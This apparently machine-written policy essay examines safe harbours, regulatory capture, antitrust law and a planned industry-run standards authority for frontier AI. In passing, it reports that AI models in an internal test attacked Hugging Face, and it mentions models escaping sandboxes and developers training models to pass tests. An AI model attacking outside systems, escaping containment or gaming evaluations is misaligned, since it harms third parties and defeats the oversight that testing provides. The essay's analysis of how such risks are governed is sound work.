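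The legal effect of complying with a standard matters as much as what the standard requires. In the invented example, suppose courts make a company pay all the losses from an incident if it lacked the $4 million control. The control then saves the company $6 million a year, so it buys the control. Now suppose a legislature creates a complete safe harbour for companies that follow a guideline that doesn't require the control. The company's share of the losses falls back to 20% and the saving drops to $1.2 million, so a company that considers only its costs won't buy the control while the guideline omits it.

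A safe harbour can still improve security at firms with few controls, because it rewards them for adopting everything on the list. It also gives them certainty, which is especially useful to small firms with no security staff, whereas a court applying *The T.J. Hooper* tells a company what it should have done only after the damage. The main drawback is that firms have less reason to adopt controls the list leaves out, and this problem grows as the list ages. Ohio's one-year grace period was reasonable for firewalls, but it is a long time for agents whose abilities may grow tenfold in that time.

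Connecticut's compromise may suit agents better. Its 2021 law protects companies that follow a listed framework from punitive damages, which courts add to punish bad conduct, but not from having to compensate the victims of a breach. Under a similar rule for agents, the retailer could avoid punitive damages by following a recognised standard. It would still have to compensate customers who could prove negligence and loss, so it would keep most of its reason to switch on the approval setting.

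## Do the standards favour the companies that write them?

When a law, a court or a large customer relies on a consortium's standard, the companies that wrote it gain some influence over their own obligations and their rivals' costs. They might leave out security measures they find expensive, or require ones smaller rivals can't afford. Existing agent standards can't impose much cost on anyone, because hardly any of them require anything. The concern is more serious for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up without government oversight. Most claims that it will favour its founders are still predictions.

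### What would count as capture

Regulatory capture means shaping rules or their enforcement to serve the regulated firms at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler's classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argues that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. Stigler thought established firms especially want control over who may enter their market. One of his examples was American trucking in the 1930s, when states tended to set lower weight limits where trucks threatened the railways more.

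Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). A critic has to say what the public interest requires, show that the rule repeatedly departs from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry tried to bring this about and plausibly succeeded. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Carpenter for the point that it isn't enough to show that companies like a rule. For example, a rule that keeps hacking tests off the internet might suit both frontier developers and the companies their models would otherwise attack.

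For a security standard, there are three main kinds of evidence to look for:

- The standard costs rivals more than its authors, and a cheaper rule would have protected the public equally well.
- The authors left out a control that works because it would have been expensive for them.
- A government drops or weakens a stricter law because the standard exists.

When a standard codifies existing practice, its cost to rivals is easy to misread as evidence of capture. Suppose three developers already spend $4 million a year each on isolating their test environments, and they write this control into a standard. They incur no extra cost, while a fourth developer has to spend $4 million a year to comply. Those figures would be the same whether the three wanted to hurt the fourth or to spread a good control. The evidence of capture would be much stronger if the fourth had an equally effective $1 million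 design and the other three refused to allow it.

Critics sometimes accuse the same standards body of being too weak to restrain its members and strong enough to shut out competitors. Both can be true, but only if someone else requires the body's approval. A voluntary certificate with easy requirements keeps nobody out of a market until banks or governments refuse to buy from companies without one.

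### Evidence of industry influence

An early study of AI companies' influence is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, who interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. The experts described these channels most often:

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
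| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that companies would get weak regulation or none, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. These are opinions from a small sample, and the counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works.

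Newer evidence casts doubt on one version of the concern, that companies win by flooding regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. A small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of commenters' citations of their own work.

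The study measures what commenters cited but doesn't show whether their comments changed the rules. A frontier developer can persuade officials without citing anything, by describing how its own systems behave, and can also meet them in private. The earlier research that Tran and colleagues review is mixed. Some studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

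Companies have a more direct role in European standards. *Bias Baked In* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. Of these, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The committee drafts the standards that can earn a presumption of compliance under the EU AI Act, so its members have an opportunity to weaken them, though the figures don't show that they have done so. Companies also employ many of the people who understand the subject, and can pay them to spend days in meetings that a small charity can't afford to attend.

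Scholars disagree about how likely regulatory capture is in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest in fast-changing industries where a few firms dominate and companies know more than their regulators, all of which is true of frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counters that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that would keep competitors out. It adds that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers and doctors. This is a fair reminder that AI developers are not the only interested party, but technology companies' past restraint is weaker evidence now that several AI developers are designing a regulator.

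The Blueprint Alliance's architecture favours its main author, Okta, more visibly than any other agent document does, because it grew out of an Okta product. This is more marketing than capture, since nobody has to follow the architecture and rivals can build products that fit it. Certificate authorities provided a better example of an industry group rejecting an inconvenient rule when they twice voted against shorter certificate lifetimes.

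### What rivals may agree on

US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, including those they make in standards bodies, and lets victims claim three times their losses. Two Supreme Court cases show how companies can use a safety standard to harm competitors.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market, and Hydrolevel had started selling a version with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the society's committee on the boiler safety code. He helped to draft a letter asking the committee about time delays, and the chairman's reply implied that devices with a delay were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then showed the reply to customers. The Court warned that a standards body can be "rife with opportunities for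 anticompetitive activity". It held the society liable because volunteers on its committee had used its authority, even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned an electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. The code allowed steel tubing for electrical wires, and a committee had proposed allowing plastic as well. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association that published the code, paid for them to attend its annual meeting and told them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The companies argued that because governments would later adopt the code, their campaign was lobbying, which antitrust law protects. The Supreme Court disagreed, because companies with a financial interest had made the decision inside a private body.

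*Allied Tube* comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The steel companies' intent was clear, their recruits decided the vote, and the rule kept out a competing product that a technical committee had been willing to accept. A frontier developer could similarly use its votes to exclude a rival's cheaper sandbox. The two decisions make such conduct risky, but they still allow companies to agree on a sandbox rule for good technical reasons through a fair process.

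Under US antitrust law, safety is a weak defence for an agreement to compete less. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider that justification. An agreement among AI developers to test their models is therefore easier to defend legally than an agreement to release them more slowly.

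Developers have been discussing both. In September 2026, four consumers sued four AI companies in San Francisco over a proposal to pace AI development, which the plaintiffs call an agreement to restrain product improvement. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had declined to join the effort for similar reasons. Meta is not a defendant. The suit doesn't target the planned Authority, but it could deter companies from joining a body that might later coordinate a slowdown.

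AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An exemption may be unnecessary for ordinary safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room than the debate suggests. For example, a 2004 law limits the damages owed by standards bodies that notify the government and use open, balanced procedures. The law doesn't protect participating companies, and a body controlled by three developers might not count as balanced.

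### From a federal watchdog to a private authority

The original plan for the Authority was stronger. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Hassabis, proposed a US standards body under federal oversight. It would resemble FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, which has real power over its members but a disappointing record on repeat misconduct. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

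Under the proposal, developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would set the ability thresholds that define a frontier model and exempt models below them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the risks became serious enough. Hassabis wanted the body to eventually develop its own secret tests, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. He hoped to have it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

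His counterparts preferred other approaches. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei favoured a federal agency that could block a model's release from the start, while OpenAI's Sam Altman favoured a US-led international forum.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already helped develop a similar plan, for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does (Bloomberg, in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Developers had reason to welcome it. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed another at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. The plan would have given the AI and financial industries a larger role in setting safety standards, but it left open which tests the regulator would use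 and who would pay for them.

By early September the White House was considering two industry-run options for an AI regulator, either a body like FINRA or a voluntary ratings scheme like the one for American films, according to Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. Zuckerberg had raised concerns about a national regulator in a call to President Trump in August.

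Accounts differ on why the plan then stalled. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Chinese journalist 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that it failed because Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang opposed it. Both could be true, since the two executives may have persuaded officials not to support the order. 李 also reports that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

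OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Later reports have not established whether it has a chief executive, a charter or a start date.

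### What the Authority would and wouldn't do

The fullest accounts of the plan come from unnamed people, and some of it was still under discussion in late September.

| Subject | Reported plan | Not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Support outside testing of models | Whether the Authority runs tests itself, and how it divides the work with the government's CAISI |
| Incidents | Set rules for reporting safety and security incidents | Who receives the reports and what the public sees |
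| Earlier promises | Turn voluntary commitments into specific practices | How strict the practices are |
| Auditors | Set qualifications for people who audit models and developers | Who chooses and pays each auditor |
| Scope | Set thresholds for which models need assessment | Where the thresholds are and who can become a member |
| Enforcement | None described | Whether it can fine or expel members or delay a release |

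Specific practices, such as checking that a hacking test is offline before it starts, would be a real improvement on the 2023 commitments. Their value depends heavily on whether the Authority can act against a member that skips them (the last row of the table). If it can't, it has little more power than the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three founders already belong. According to 李, one person who worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concern about risk by creating a new institution.

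The founders could give the Authority some power by contract, by agreeing to pay a large penalty for a violation or to let the Authority publish an auditor's findings without their consent. The contract wouldn't bind a developer that refused to sign, and a founder that disliked a decision might leave. It could keep selling its models after leaving, whereas a merchant that breaks with the payment card networks loses its card sales.

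The choice of leaders also matters. The founders have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He advised the White House on AI until June and was previously a partner at a venture capital firm. 李 lists possible scientific advisers, including Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The founders had not yet contacted everyone on the list. The names suggest that the founders want serious experts, and that experts without ties to the companies or the government are hard to find.

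### Smaller and open-weight developers

Testing and auditing have fixed costs, which are easier for a large company to bear. If they came to $10 million a year, they would equal 0.05% of sales for a developer with $20 billion in annual sales and 20% for one with $50 million. If customers came to expect the Authority's approval, the small developer might have to give up or sell itself to a larger one.

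The Authority could avoid much of this problem by covering only frontier models, whose developers can usually raise far more than $10 million. Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, according to 李. The founders would therefore start by imposing costs on themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a simple plan to exclude rivals. But the Authority would also decide when other developers' models reach the threshold, and those developers might then have to meet standards they did not help write.

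Even a well-intentioned body would find it difficult to set the threshold fairly. A threshold fixed at one level of ability will cover more and more small developers as powerful models become cheaper to build. One that rises with the best models keeps small developers exempt, but it also exempts models that the Authority would have considered dangerous a year earlier. Both founders with large budgets and people who care only about safety would have reason to prefer a fixed threshold.

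A rule that developers must repair serious flaws after release, which Hassabis wants, would also be much harder for open-weight developers to satisfy, even well-funded ones. When someone finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, its developer can repair the model on its own servers and suspend the users who exploited it. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

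Such a rule isn't necessarily capture, because a dangerous model that nobody can recall puts the public at risk. But open models also benefit the public, including in security, as Hugging Face found when it used one to investigate the July attack. A fair rule might require developers to do more testing before releasing a model they can't later withdraw. If the founders chose a ban without explaining why extra testing wouldn't be enough, the accusation of capture would be much more convincing.

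### The case for letting industry write the rules

The main argument for industry-written rules is expertise. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a law paper by Kevin Frazier that argues the government knows far less about AI than developers do and that its procedures are too slow. Other countries may also trust an independent evaluator more than the US government. Frazier considers this argument serious but incomplete, because self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways.

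Companies' expertise is a better reason to let them help design tests than to let them decide what counts as a pass. An engineer at OpenAI may know better than any official how a model could escape a sandbox. But that engineer is not necessarily better qualified to decide how much risk of escape the public should accept, and OpenAI has a financial interest in that decision.

Industry also has the advantage of speed. The Open Secure AI Alliance drafted its SAFE reporting scheme far faster than NIST drafted its list of attacks on agents. But both are still drafts, and a private group may slow down once its members have to agree on something that costs them money.

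Supporters can also point out that Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety, so the realistic alternative to a private authority may be nothing. That argument may be weaker by next year. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a report for California's governor recommended in November that the state be able to issue emergency shutdown orders and limit AI systems' ability to improve themselves. The governor-elect said he would start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. If the Authority's founders argue that it makes such laws unnecessary, the public could end up worse off than if they had never created the Authority.

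The founders' conduct so far doesn't clearly fit that story. According to Stan, they originally wanted federal oversight. Amodei published a legislative proposal for testing frontier models and promised substantial money to support it. But Hashim and colleagues report that a public statement by people who otherwise disagree widely about AI accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". To show that under Carpenter and Moss's test, the critics would need to identify a provision that helps Anthropic and harms the public. Showing that a law suits Anthropic wouldn't be enough, because a company that has already invested in safety will naturally prefer laws that require such investment.

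### A rival coalition

The Open Secure AI Alliance has its own commercial interests. NVIDIA, which launched it, sells chips to companies that run their own models, so it benefits when good open-weight models are widely available. The Alliance's objection to blanket restrictions on such models might be right, but it comes from companies that could lose a lot of money under those restrictions.

The Alliance's SAFE scheme and the planned Authority would also burden different companies. Under SAFE, the Alliance asks members to report incidents after they happen. An open-weight developer whose model runs on other people's computers would often have no record of an incident to report, so much of the work would fall on the companies that run agents. The Authority would concentrate on testing models before release. That work falls on developers, and the three founders already do it. Each coalition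 seems to have started with rules that many of its members can accept. One would expect this from self-interested companies, and it doesn't prove that either set of rules is bad.

The coalitions overlap. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum. Meta, which has given away the weights of many of its models, isn't in the Alliance but opposed a national regulator. Meta and NVIDIA signed the September accord, which contains no penalties.

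The stalled executive order shows why a search for capture should extend beyond the Authority's founders. If 李's account is right, two companies outside the Authority helped to stop the version with federal oversight, which would meet the intent and action part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Whether this also harmed the public depends on how good the federal body would have been, and that body might have deferred to its industry funders anyway.

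With two separate schemes, a company that runs an agent on one of the founders' models might have to report the same incident to both SAFE and the Authority under different rules. Companies might also join whichever scheme has weaker requirements. But each coalition has a strong incentive to expose weak rules in the other's scheme, which would bring more scrutiny than the chemical industry's self-assessments received.

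### Ways to limit the founders' control

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, compares industry-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, tries to limit this kind of conflict of interest by giving public members a majority on its board, but those members can have conflicts of their own.

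Their remedy is to separate three tasks and the money that pays for them:

- **Writing the standards.** A group with no money from AI companies would decide, for example, how isolated a test environment has to be.
- **Building the tools.** AI companies would pay for shared software to check that isolation, perhaps through an existing engineering group such as MLCommons.
- **Evaluating the models.** Public-interest institutions would run the checks. One pairing could be the research organisation RAND, for national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, for civil rights.

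This would make it much harder for a founder to influence the pass mark by threatening to withdraw its money. An authority with three equal funders would lose a third of its income if one left, while FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms. The proposal's main gap is that writing the standards still requires neutral funding. A government could provide it, but the federal government has so far been reluctant to take charge, and charities that fund AI safety work have their own views about the industry.

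Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to commit money and access for several years, including access to models they use only internally. Access to internal models is essential for incidents like the one in July, when models in an internal test attacked Hugging Face. Companies now usually grant access one release at a time and can refuse it. Evaluators would need strong security, because a body with early access to every developer's models would be an exceptional target for spies.

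Another recommendation is to certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, instead of one model on one date. The monitoring is probably more important, because process certificates seem to have achieved little in the chemical industry and payment card controls often lapsed between audits.

Frazier (2026) argues in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that the Constitution generally bars Congress from giving a private body coercive power unless public officials supervise it and keep the final say. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 another federal court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

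The problem grows with the body's power. If the Authority only publishes advice, it raises few constitutional questions because it forces nobody to act. If a law required developers to get the Authority's approval before releasing a model, the Authority would need government review, appeals and fair procedures. These would slow it down, and speed was one of the main reasons for using a private body. Supervision also has a legal advantage. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held the exchange liable under antitrust law for cutting off a dealer without a hearing, partly because the SEC had no power to review the decision. An unsupervised authority that excluded a rival could face a similar claim.

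Frazier therefore proposes several small evaluation bodies instead of one, each under an agency with expertise in its subject. A cybersecurity body might answer to CISA, and a biological one to the health department. CAISI would set the thresholds and a minimum standard for all of them, and a public agency would make or review any decision to block a model. Having several bodies would prevent one group of companies from controlling every rule. It could also burden developers of general-purpose models, who might need approval from more than one body. Frazier acknowledges that companies could try to choose the most lenient one.

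Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy argues in the Washington Examiner that the members should not control which companies the rules cover. He also wants any compulsory scheme to expire after five years unless Congress renews it. An expiry date is most useful if somebody has measured the scheme's effects by then, but most earlier schemes reached their fifth year without a good evaluation.

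### Which claims of capture have evidence

The evidence is strongest for older industries and weakest for the Authority, which has no published rules to examine.

| Claim | Status | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies have misused safety standards against a rival | Shown for boilers and electrical tubing | Already in court records |
| Industry groups reject rules that their members find costly | Shown for web certificates | Already in published votes |
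| Meta and NVIDIA helped to stop a body with federal oversight | Reported, from unnamed sources | White House records, or accounts from named officials |
| The Authority will burden its founders' rivals | Prediction | Each developer's costs, and any cheaper rules that the founders rejected |
| The Authority will leave out controls that its founders dislike | Prediction | Early drafts, and comments from independent engineers |
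| The Authority will displace stronger laws | Prediction | Whether its founders cite it when they oppose a bill, and whether legislators then weaken the bill |

The founders could make the three predictions much easier to test by publishing the Authority's drafts, its votes and the reasons for each threshold. Outsiders could then see, for example, whether a proposal to require offline hacking tests failed and which developers voted against it. The CA/Browser Forum already publishes its votes by company name.
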